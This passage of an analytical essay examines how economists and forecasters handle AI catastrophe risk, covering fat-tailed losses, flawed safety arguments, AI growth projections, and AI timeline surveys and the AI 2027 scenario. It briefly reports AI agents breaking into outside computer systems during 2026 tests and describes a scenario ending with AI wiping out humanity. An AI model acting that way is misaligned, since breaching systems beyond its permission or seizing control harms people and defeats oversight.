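All of these models limit the loss, because death counts as zero and nothing is worse. Without that limit, an expected loss can be infinite. For example, a loss of 1 might have a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 a probability of 1/4, a loss of 4 a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each outcome adds 1/2 to the expected loss, so an analyst who stops after ten outcomes gets 5, and one who stops after a hundred gets 50. A distribution whose extreme outcomes become unlikely this slowly has a fat tail. If the probability fell by three quarters at each step instead of by half, the expected loss would be finite.

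The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) that fat tails are hard to avoid when nobody has seen the kind of event in question. An analyst who doesn't know how variable the climate is has to average over many possible degrees of variability, and the most variable ones make extreme outcomes more likely. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the expected loss has no upper bound. More data thins the tail, but in his model never enough to make the expected loss finite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then breaks down, because any safeguard that helps in the worst cases seems to be worth any price.

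In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus agreed that Weitzman made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. But he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Either thin tails or a limit on how bad outcomes can get is enough to avoid the infinity. Weitzman defended his position, and in a 2011 symposium that included Nordhaus, he said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" of his approach than to its particulars.

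Nordhaus's reply seems right about the infinite expected loss, and the dispute matters less for AI than it might appear. Extinction is a bounded loss if each life has finite value and future generations don't count without limit, and Jones gets large spending figures without any fat tail. Weitzman's argument about the cut-off still applies to AI. An analyst who drops every outcome beyond some point because it is too unlikely may be removing most of the expected loss, and won't be able to tell from the remaining data.

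### When the estimate itself may be wrong

One way to defend a baseline is to say that experts have studied the catastrophe and found its probability negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a tiny estimate can't be taken at face value, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $r$ be the risk if the argument is sound, $s$ the risk if it is flawed, and $q$ the chance that it is flawed. Then

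$$\text{overall risk} = (1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

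Most research has a higher than one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which put the risk of a disaster from exotic "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

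The analysis did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is a danger.

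Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. For the larger collider at CERN, physicists argued first that any microscopic black hole would evaporate. Second, a black hole that didn't evaporate could be dangerous, while those made by natural collisions were harmless, only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they can't do. Third, even if both of those arguments failed, the long lives of certain stars would rule out the dangerous kinds. All three arguments would have to fail for a black hole to be dangerous, which is more reassuring than a single very small number, such as the probability below $10^{-40}$ that one of the physicists mentioned in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

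For AI, the correction matters mainly to people who think the risk is close to zero. Someone who puts it at one in a million, but admits a 5% chance of being badly wrong and a 1% risk in that case, should say 0.05%. This is 500 times higher, though still too low to justify the safeguard in the earlier example. A small chance of error changes an estimate of 10% very little, and it should lower an estimate of 95%.

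### The case against using the probabilities

The formula from Ord and colleagues requires a value for the risk if the argument fails, and they concede that people "have very little idea" what it should be. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think the same is true of every number in the debate. They argue that a forecaster who allows for being wrong must be guessing, because no one can use a model to estimate the chance that it is wrong.

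Narayanan and Kapoor object that a company may act on a hunch, but a government must justify its restrictions to the people they burden, such as developers who would have to stop releasing open models. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory, as with physics and asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. The third is personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records.

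They also say that a track record can't show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better on one common scoring rule, and about a trillion on another. Forecasters may also lean towards high probabilities, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up the subject and because some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens.

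Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about people multiplying a guessed probability by billions of lives, because even a 1% risk would then seem to justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They still want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

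### What survives of the objection

A government that rejects the safeguard because nobody can justify the 5% ends up without the safeguard, just as if the risk were zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which predates the essay, makes the general point that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor's test has the same effect. The safeguard's whole benefit comes from the tail, so it can't help "if the risk is negligible", and the test would reject it even if the true risk were 50%.

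A reader asks in a comment under the essay why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable when applied to a ban on open models. It is a much less convincing reason not to fund safety research, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

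The comparison with Pascal also doesn't apply to much of the case for spending. Jones uses no infinities and gives future people no weight in his main results. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on prevention, even without special concern for the far future. These arguments still need a probability, but a rough one is often enough. If the analysis counts the value of lives, the example safeguard is worth its cost at any risk above 0.17%, and both tournament medians are higher than that. If it counts only output, the safeguard is worth its cost at the experts' 3% but not at 0.38%.

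The argument about track records is weaker than it looks, because almost all of the imagined questions concern events that aren't rare. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives 1% to each of 2,000 unlikely events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. About 10 of them will happen. If the forecasts were right, about 20 would, and the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would be about 1%. So a test can catch a habit of overestimating rare events, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it can't show that someone who judges bank failures and dam collapses well can also judge extinction by AI.

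Some choices change within the range of reasonable guesses about risk. In Jones's simpler model with a risk aversion of 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, and never to switch it on if the risk is 2%. Current evidence can't separate those two numbers, so a probability estimate can't settle whether to stop AI development. People who cite a low estimate as a reason to carry on face the same problem.

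Their demand for justification also applies to the estimate of how far a safeguard would reduce the risk, which gets much less attention. The example assumed that the safeguard halves a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it removed only a tenth of that chance, it would prevent expected losses of 0.5% of output even if the catastrophe destroyed everything. The safeguard costs 1% of output, so it wouldn't pay on output alone.

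## What economic projections of AI leave out

Anyone weighing the cost of a safeguard needs some idea of how AI will affect the economy if nothing goes badly wrong. Economists have published several such projections. They usually state what they left out, but abstracts and news stories often omit this.

### Three scenarios without probabilities

The most detailed projection comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to the start of 2030 as a large set of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Output depends on three inputs: the share of tasks AI can do, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises their productivity when they do. Other inputs determine who gains, such as how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them and how hard it is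 for displaced office workers to find a different kind of job.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | – | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
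| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |

Each of the first three inputs is less than four times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but they multiply each other, so the gain in GDP is 20 times as large. The gain is also very uneven. In the extreme scenario, wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% higher.

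Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". They want to turn vague disagreements about AI into disagreements about a few measurable things, such as the share of firms using it. That is sensible and doesn't require probabilities, but without them a reader who wants a single number has to pick a scenario, and the obvious pick is the middle one. Economists will give probabilities for AI scenarios when asked, as they have for the Forecasting Research Institute.

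Korinek and colleagues make the middle scenario more tempting to pick by reporting in the abstract that it fits what the public expects. They surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, fed the answers into the model and got median growth of 5.3% in 2030. Their questions covered how capable, widely used and productive AI would be, whether it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Someone who expected AI to kill millions of people by 2030 had no way to say so, and the model couldn't have used the answer. The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied, with a quarter of respondents giving answers that imply growth of about 10% or more.

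Korinek and colleagues list forces that the model omits, including "catastrophic risks" and "possible financial market disruptions", and add that all of these could be important in any of the scenarios. The model also has no mechanism by which people who lose their jobs spend less, causing further job losses. These omissions probably make the scenarios too optimistic.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also can't generate a singularity, which in growth economics means output accelerating so fast that, on paper, it becomes infinite by a finite date. Research in the model still depends on physical tasks that AI can't do, and the model omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6% to the economy's stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say the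 estimated effects on innovation are likely a lower bound.

So the "extreme" scenario is extreme only among futures with neither a catastrophe nor an explosion in growth. This scope was chosen deliberately. Jones has modelled how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the sake of growth. He also helped write the paper on singularities, and Korinek co-wrote another on explosive growth driven by automated research. This model can't reproduce the results of either paper.

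A rough calculation shows how much the missing catastrophe could matter. Let $g$ be AI's gain in GDP over the no-AI path, and let $p$ be the probability that an AI catastrophe has destroyed all output by 2030. Expected output, as a multiple of the no-AI path, is $(1-p)(1+g)$. The average gain disappears when this equals 1, which happens at

$$p = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

If the modest scenario is right about growth, a catastrophe risk of 1.6% would be enough to cancel AI's expected contribution to GDP. The threshold is 7.7% for the substantial scenario and 24.5% for the extreme one. None of these is an estimate of the risk, and counting lives as well as output would lower all three. By comparison, Korinek and colleagues do test how their results depend on the supply of capital, and the extreme scenario's gain ranges from 21% to 43%.

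The caveats are on page 5 of the paper. The abstract, on page 1, gives the 15% growth figure and the unemployment of nearly one in five office and professional workers, but doesn't mention the exclusions or the lack of probabilities. The omission therefore began in the paper itself, before any press coverage.

Other economists then cited the numbers without the condition. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that such growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their introduction points out that "even" Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario, but doesn't mention that the model excludes research-driven explosions by construction. The model is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because it can't rule out explosive growth by one of the main routes if it leaves that route out.

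### The Dallas Fed's chart

A forecaster can also chart both extremes without telling readers how likely they are. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), Wynne and Derr, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plotted US GDP per person since 1870 and extended it to 2050 along four lines. The first follows the historical trend of about 1.9% a year. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. The third rises steeply in a "benign" singularity, in which machines can produce everything and scarcity ends. The fourth falls to zero because malevolent machines have driven humanity extinct.

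Wynne and Derr described the two singularity lines as hypothetical. They wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either, and that the 0.3-point boost might be "more reasonable". That boost would add only a few thousand dollars per person by 2050. They took the 0.3 figure from the bottom of a range by Goldman Sachs economists, which went up to 3.0 points and had a median of 1.5.

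When the authors cite a lack of evidence for giving extinction much weight, they could mean that it is very unlikely or that they don't know how likely it is. A reader deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs to know which, and the authors could have made this clear by giving a probability, even a rough range.

The chart drew criticism for including the extreme lines at all. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Richey complained that they weren't based on any model, regression or spreadsheet. "These aren't risk models or tail-event simulations," he wrote. "They're simply stories with axes." He thought the serious line was the historical trend, which had held through world wars, oil shocks and the arrival of the internet.

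Richey is right that nobody calculated the lines, and their appearance in a central bank's chart may give them undeserved authority. The steady trend is evidence against the soaring line, since earlier technologies that looked just as important at the time didn't make growth soar. It is much weaker evidence against the falling line, because no record of economic growth can include a human extinction. If both lines had been deleted, readers could easily have mistaken the chart for the full range of possibilities.

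News coverage included the extreme scenarios but turned a tentative illustration into a prediction. Wynne and Derr had written only that a "more reasonable scenario might be" one with a 0.3-point boost. In his Financial Times column *Who's right about AI*, Thornhill opened with the extinction line and joked about its effect on GDP, but he called the 0.3-point scenario the researchers' "central forecast". Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* called it "still the most likely one".

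Moneywise improved on the original in other ways. It reported that 0.3 points was the floor of Goldman's range, and that the median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5%. It also reported a gap in Wynne and Derr's chart. One of the four lines showed human extinction, but Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank had noticed that none showed AI turning out to be "a damp squib", with an investment bubble that bursts or deflates and almost no gain in productivity.

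Anyone who read only Wynne and Derr's abstract would also have missed the extinction line. The abstract says AI could "drastically alter the economy in relatively short order", which could describe the good singularity as easily as the bad one.

### When the AI risk is a market crash

Official forecasters have the opposite gap to the Dallas chart. Their AI scenarios are mostly about the bust, and they rarely go further.

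In January 2026, the IMF warned that a rethink of AI's productivity gains could cut investment and set off an abrupt fall in financial markets. The Associated Press led with the 3.3% growth forecast, while PYMNTS put the warning in its headline, *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*. In its April summary, the IMF again listed a reassessment of expectations about AI among the risks to its forecast.

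By October, AI had become one of the main supports of the IMF's baseline forecast. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reported for Reuters that the forecast had improved slightly, largely because of continued strong investment in AI infrastructure. The baseline assumes that the boom will moderate and does not include a crash. The Associated Press reported that an IMF official listed an AI-related fall in share prices among the risks, along with rising bond yields and cyberthreats to the financial system.

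This baseline therefore includes the good news about AI and a gentle slowdown, but not a sudden stop. The October volume has a box on the risks around the baseline, with a chart of the uncertainty in the growth forecast. The IMF gives only one scenario its own table there, a "Commodity and Bond Market Scenario". AI shares may well fall in a bond market crisis, but judging by the title, they aren't the scenario's focus.

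The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, made the AI crash more prominent in its December outlook. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a baseline of 3.2% world growth in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years. OECD economists also modelled a worse case in which energy prices stay high, share prices fall further and investors demand more compensation for risk. This would cut 2027 growth by about 0.7 percentage points, to roughly 2.6%. *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (The News International, 2026) puts the loss in 2028 at 0.6 points.

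The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said at the launch that this scenario wasn't the baseline. It combines an AI crash with an energy shock, so it doesn't show the cost of the crash alone. A Bloomberg simulation that 冯 also reports is closer to an AI crash alone. In it, US share prices fall by 20%, borrowing becomes more expensive for risky companies, and data-centre investment pauses. World GDP is 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and damage to the banks could make the loss larger.

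News outlets emphasised different parts of the OECD's outlook. On the day of the launch, the headline of Euronews' *Global economy to grow 3.2% in 2026 despite energy shock, OECD says* (2026) gave the baseline forecast. The headline of Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* (2026) reported that the OECD had found a "significant risk" of a market crash fuelled by AI. Both headlines are fair to the outlook, but the first leaves out the risk of a crash and the second leaves out the OECD's fairly good central projection. The word "significant" also doesn't specify how likely a crash is.

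OECD economists considered AI accidents, which is unusual for an economic outlook. 冯 reports that they noted in a separate box that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests in 2026. They estimated that a serious AI failure, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure, could cost the United States between $11 billion and $85 billion. The upper figure is about 0.3% of a year's GDP. They were less certain about indirect effects, such as the deposit withdrawals and reduced lending that past cyberattacks on banks have caused. This analysis goes beyond share prices, but an accident of that size would be far smaller than a catastrophe.

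In economic writing, "AI risk" often means the risk of losing money. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a September column by Duncan Weldon for an economics centre in Chicago, begins with the recent publicity about AI staff who fear human extinction. Weldon then writes that "whether one takes this scenario seriously or not", there are plenty of other AI risks, and turns to overvalued shares and the concentration of investment in a few companies. The biggest cloud-computing firms look set to invest around $800 billion this year. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, which it considers normal for a major new technology.

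Economists have good reasons to concentrate on financial crashes. Crashes have happened many times, the data on them are good, and finance ministries know what to do about them. These forecasts also cover short periods. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would be less than 0.3% over the next two, so including it would hardly change a two-year growth forecast. Leaving catastrophe off the list of risks is harder to defend, because readers may assume that a section on AI risks covers all the serious ones.

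A central forecast gives little information even about the risk of a crash. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a December poll of US macroeconomists who expect continued growth and most often date the next recession to 2029 or later. They think the most likely cause of that recession is a collapse in AI spending. Menzie Chinn, who wrote the post, notes that the median growth forecast "doesn't show the dispersion and skew", so he plots it with the respondents' average 10th and 90th percentiles. He adds that it is easy to imagine larger shocks to AI financing than the current baseline includes.

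| Projection | Central figure | Left outside it | Probabilities for AI tails | Summaries and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | None by design; 5.4% US growth in the middle scenario | Catastrophe, financial disruption, singularity | None | Exclusions absent from the abstract |
| Wynne and Derr | 0.3 points of extra productivity growth | An AI bust; both singularities are on the chart | None, only "little empirical evidence" | Extremes made headlines; "more reasonable" became "most likely" |
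| IMF, October 2026 | 3.1% world growth in 2026 | A fall in AI share prices | None in the news reports | One risk among several |
| OECD, December 2026 | 3.2% world growth in 2026 | Market crash with high energy prices | None in the news reports | Headlines gave either the baseline or the crash |

### The case for a moderate baseline

Economists can choose a moderate central figure and still be optimistic about the technology. Moll and Imas call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think its capabilities are already exploding. But they consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than the double-digit rates people at AI companies often predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year.

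Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, which would already be a huge change. At 16.6%, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. People who would dismiss increases of that size may still accept the growth rate that implies them.

They concede that nothing in standard theory forbids such growth. In an ordinary economy, adding more machines helps less and less because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can replace the workers, that limit goes away, and a textbook model with innocent-looking numbers explodes. But Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth in practice needs five things to be true together:

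- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. Suppose, for illustration, that automated goods make up 20% of spending and their output grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. GDP then grows by (0.2 × 30) + (0.8 × 2), or 7.6%. If automation makes those goods so cheap that they fall to 10% of spending, GDP growth drops to 4.8%, even though their output still grows by 30% a year. As their share of spending falls, the economy's growth increasingly depends on whatever AI can't do.

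This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a moderate growth figure shows a failure to take AI seriously, and a good reason not to move a central forecast to 15% just because models are improving quickly. It is less convincing as an estimate of the size of the upper tail. If each of the five conditions had a 60% chance and they were independent, all five would hold about 8% of the time. If they tended to hold or fail together, that chance could be much closer to 60%. Fast automation and automated research, at least, seem likely to occur together.

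The fifth condition may not be necessary. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% although faster research contributes almost nothing. One or two years of double-digit growth apparently don't require explosive research, but the scenario stops in 2030, and sustaining such a rate for another decade might well require it.

Moll and Imas say they "are not making a forecast", and the 4 to 5% growth figure is also conditional. They list cyber incidents as an obstacle to double-digit growth, but a bad enough incident would also prevent 4% growth, as would a bad enough war or AI catastrophe. They argue that growth is unlikely to be much higher than the baseline, but their argument gives no reason to think it won't be far lower.

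If Moll and Imas are right, AI capabilities can explode for years before much of it shows up in GDP, because firms, customers and physical inputs hold growth back. An AI system could help someone build a biological weapon during that time, so a moderate growth forecast would offer little reassurance about safety.

The two economists have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% every year through 2033. The bet is a commendable way to back a claim about the upper tail, but a catastrophe would also keep growth below 15%, so winning wouldn't show that the baseline was right.

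## What AI timelines and company plans assume away

AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on GDP, so people who worry about it usually pay more attention to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. Anyone who makes a timeline has to decide whether to count events that would stop or slow the research, such as a war, an economic collapse or a government ban. Similarly, AI companies writing safety plans have to decide whether to allow for sudden jumps in ability, because a plan that works if AI improves gradually may fail if it doesn't.

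### Two dates from one survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs some of the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

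In response to another question, 774 people estimated when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. The question included no assumption about disruption.

Both dates are outdated. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the 2023 answers are themselves three years old. The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is still useful, because it seems to measure the effect of assuming away wars and collapses. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two questions are about nearly the same event, yet respondents who were free to consider such disruptions gave a much later date.

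Grace and colleagues list the assumption as one possible cause of the gap, and the 10% dates provide a rough way to test it. Let $F(t)$ be the chance of such AI by year $t$ if nothing disrupts science, and let $S(t)$ be the chance that no disruption has happened by then. If the two are independent, the chance of such AI with disruptions counted is at least $F(t) \times S(t)$, because AI can also arrive before a disruption does. A straight line between the survey's 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 puts $F(2037)$ at about 30%. For disruptions alone to lower this to the 10% that respondents gave for full automation,

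$$0.30 \times S(2037) \le 0.10, \quad \text{so } S(2037) \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The researchers would have had to see at least a two-in-three chance that something would badly disrupt science within 14 years. It is hard to believe they did, so most of the gap probably has other causes.

There are several possible explanations. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and thinking about examples may have made them more cautious. Some may have assumed that "occupations" included physical work and "tasks" did not. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

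Wording changed the answers a lot even when the assumption stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist by fixed years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 in the second's. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the size of the assumption's effect. It also shows that a question without a condition doesn't necessarily produce an unconditional forecast, since respondents may never have thought about disruption.

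The condition is also vague. The questionnaire for the previous round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), does not define "major negative disruption". A nuclear war would surely count, but it is unclear whether a treaty that halted AI research or a disaster caused by a less capable AI system would.

### Why the survey's answers don't multiply

The survey's chances of advanced AI arriving and of it turning out badly can't simply be multiplied to get an overall risk, because the two questions have different conditions. When AI Impacts asked about outcomes, with options from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", it told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence "will at some point exist".

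Let $H$ be the event that such AI exists and $D$ a major disruption to science. The overall chance of an extremely bad outcome from such AI is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid H) \times P(H)$$

and the second factor is

$$P(H) = P(H \mid \text{no } D)\,P(\text{no } D) + P(H \mid D)\,P(D)$$

The outcomes question gives the first factor, and the timeline question gives $P(H \mid \text{no } D)$ for particular years. Neither gives the chance of a disruption or the chance that AI arrives despite one.

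Those two numbers would still not be enough, because the danger may depend on when AI arrives. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AI arrives before 2047, and that the risk of an extremely bad outcome is 10% if it does and 2% if it arrives later. The researcher's overall risk estimate would then be 6%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of arrival before 2047 gives a 3% risk from early AI, but the correct figure is 5%, which is 50% of the 10% risk.

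The survey also asked directly about the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, so readers don't need the multiplication. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of the question, one of which set a hundred-year limit. The median answer to each version in 2023 was 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little about the subject, so the result isn't due only to worried researchers being more willing to take part. AI Impacts still recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

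AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 and has kept its questions almost identical from year to year. That makes it possible to track changes in opinion, but it also preserves the mismatch between the two conditions.

### How a most likely year became a median

A forecast that includes a catastrophe can also mislead if readers mistake it for a central estimate. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

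Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely. When the team started writing, the scenario's dates were close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

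By the time the team published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The others had later medians, some in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about 80% of the futures they thought possible.

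In AI timelines, the most likely year is often earlier than the median, because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the full automation of coding shows how skewed the dates can be. His 10th percentile was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90th percentile October 2070, so the median was almost 16 times as far from the 90th percentile as from the 10th.

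Some newspapers overlooked this difference when they covered the new forecasts the group published at the end of 2025. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with a new model's output with its inputs set to their medians. Some also presented the model's default prediction as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs.

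Kokotajlo had changed his mind, but by less than this comparison implied. In April 2025 his median forecast for AGI was 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. Counting 2028 as mid-2028, as the group does with bare years in its own records, his median moved back by about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 makes the delay look like three and a half years.

The AI Futures Project was also partly at fault. It concedes that the journalists' mistake was easy to make, because it hadn't reported the old medians or the new most likely year very prominently. *AI 2027* said several times that its dates were uncertain, but the year in its title was a much stronger signal than those caveats.

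### What "all things considered" left out

The new forecasts came from the AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025. One of its main milestones is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate when this will happen, the original model extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI systems could complete, and adjusted for growth in computing power and for AI's help with AI research. Running it many times with different inputs produces a distribution of dates.

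Lifland adjusted the model's output to get his own forecast. With his inputs, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved these to mid 2032 and 2085, mainly because he thought the model probably contained mistakes nobody had found yet and that a shortage of training data might slow progress. The adjustment added about a year and a half to the median but 23 years to the 90th percentile, so anyone who saw only the medians would have missed most of it.

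He corrected the model's forecast in the opposite direction for a later milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. His median was a year and a half earlier than the model's. The AI Futures Project explains that the model left out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy, either of which could speed up the later stages.

These reasons are about technology and don't include war, regulation or catastrophe. Yet the group called the adjusted numbers "all-things-considered" forecasts and defined them as forecasts of "what will happen in the world". Under that definition, the forecasts should have included the possibility of a law pausing AI research for five years, weighted by whatever probability Lifland gave it.

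In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed that no such slowdown would happen. They decided that all their forecasts would from then on be conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, and they edited the supplement to match.

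| Published | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid 2032 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | As fast as technically feasible |

The table doesn't show how much of each change came from new evidence and how much, if any, came from the new condition. The forecasters attribute the changes to evidence and better modelling, and the condition may have made little difference because some of them already assumed no slowdown. But a forecaster who had allowed for a pause would get an earlier date just by no longer doing so.

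The forecasters in this example are specialists who publish their inputs, keep records of their old forecasts and correct themselves in public, yet they worked for months without agreeing on what their forecasts assumed. Most people who name a year for AGI in an interview have probably thought less about their assumptions.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still labels the August forecasts in its chart "all-things-considered", although they now take account of everything the forecasters know about the technology only on the assumption that nobody slows it down. The paper states this condition directly above the chart.

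### The case for a technical forecast

The AI Futures Project argues that a forecast of what is technically feasible is more informative than one that tries to allow for various levels of slowdown. This is clearly true for some readers, such as a government deciding whether to slow AI down, which needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. A forecast that already included a 30% chance of government action would partly be a forecast of the government's own decision.

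A technical forecast is also easier to check. Lifland and colleagues give a simple version with only three inputs. The first is the coding uplift, $U$, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The second is the time $d$ in which $U-1$ doubles, and the third is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. The wait is then

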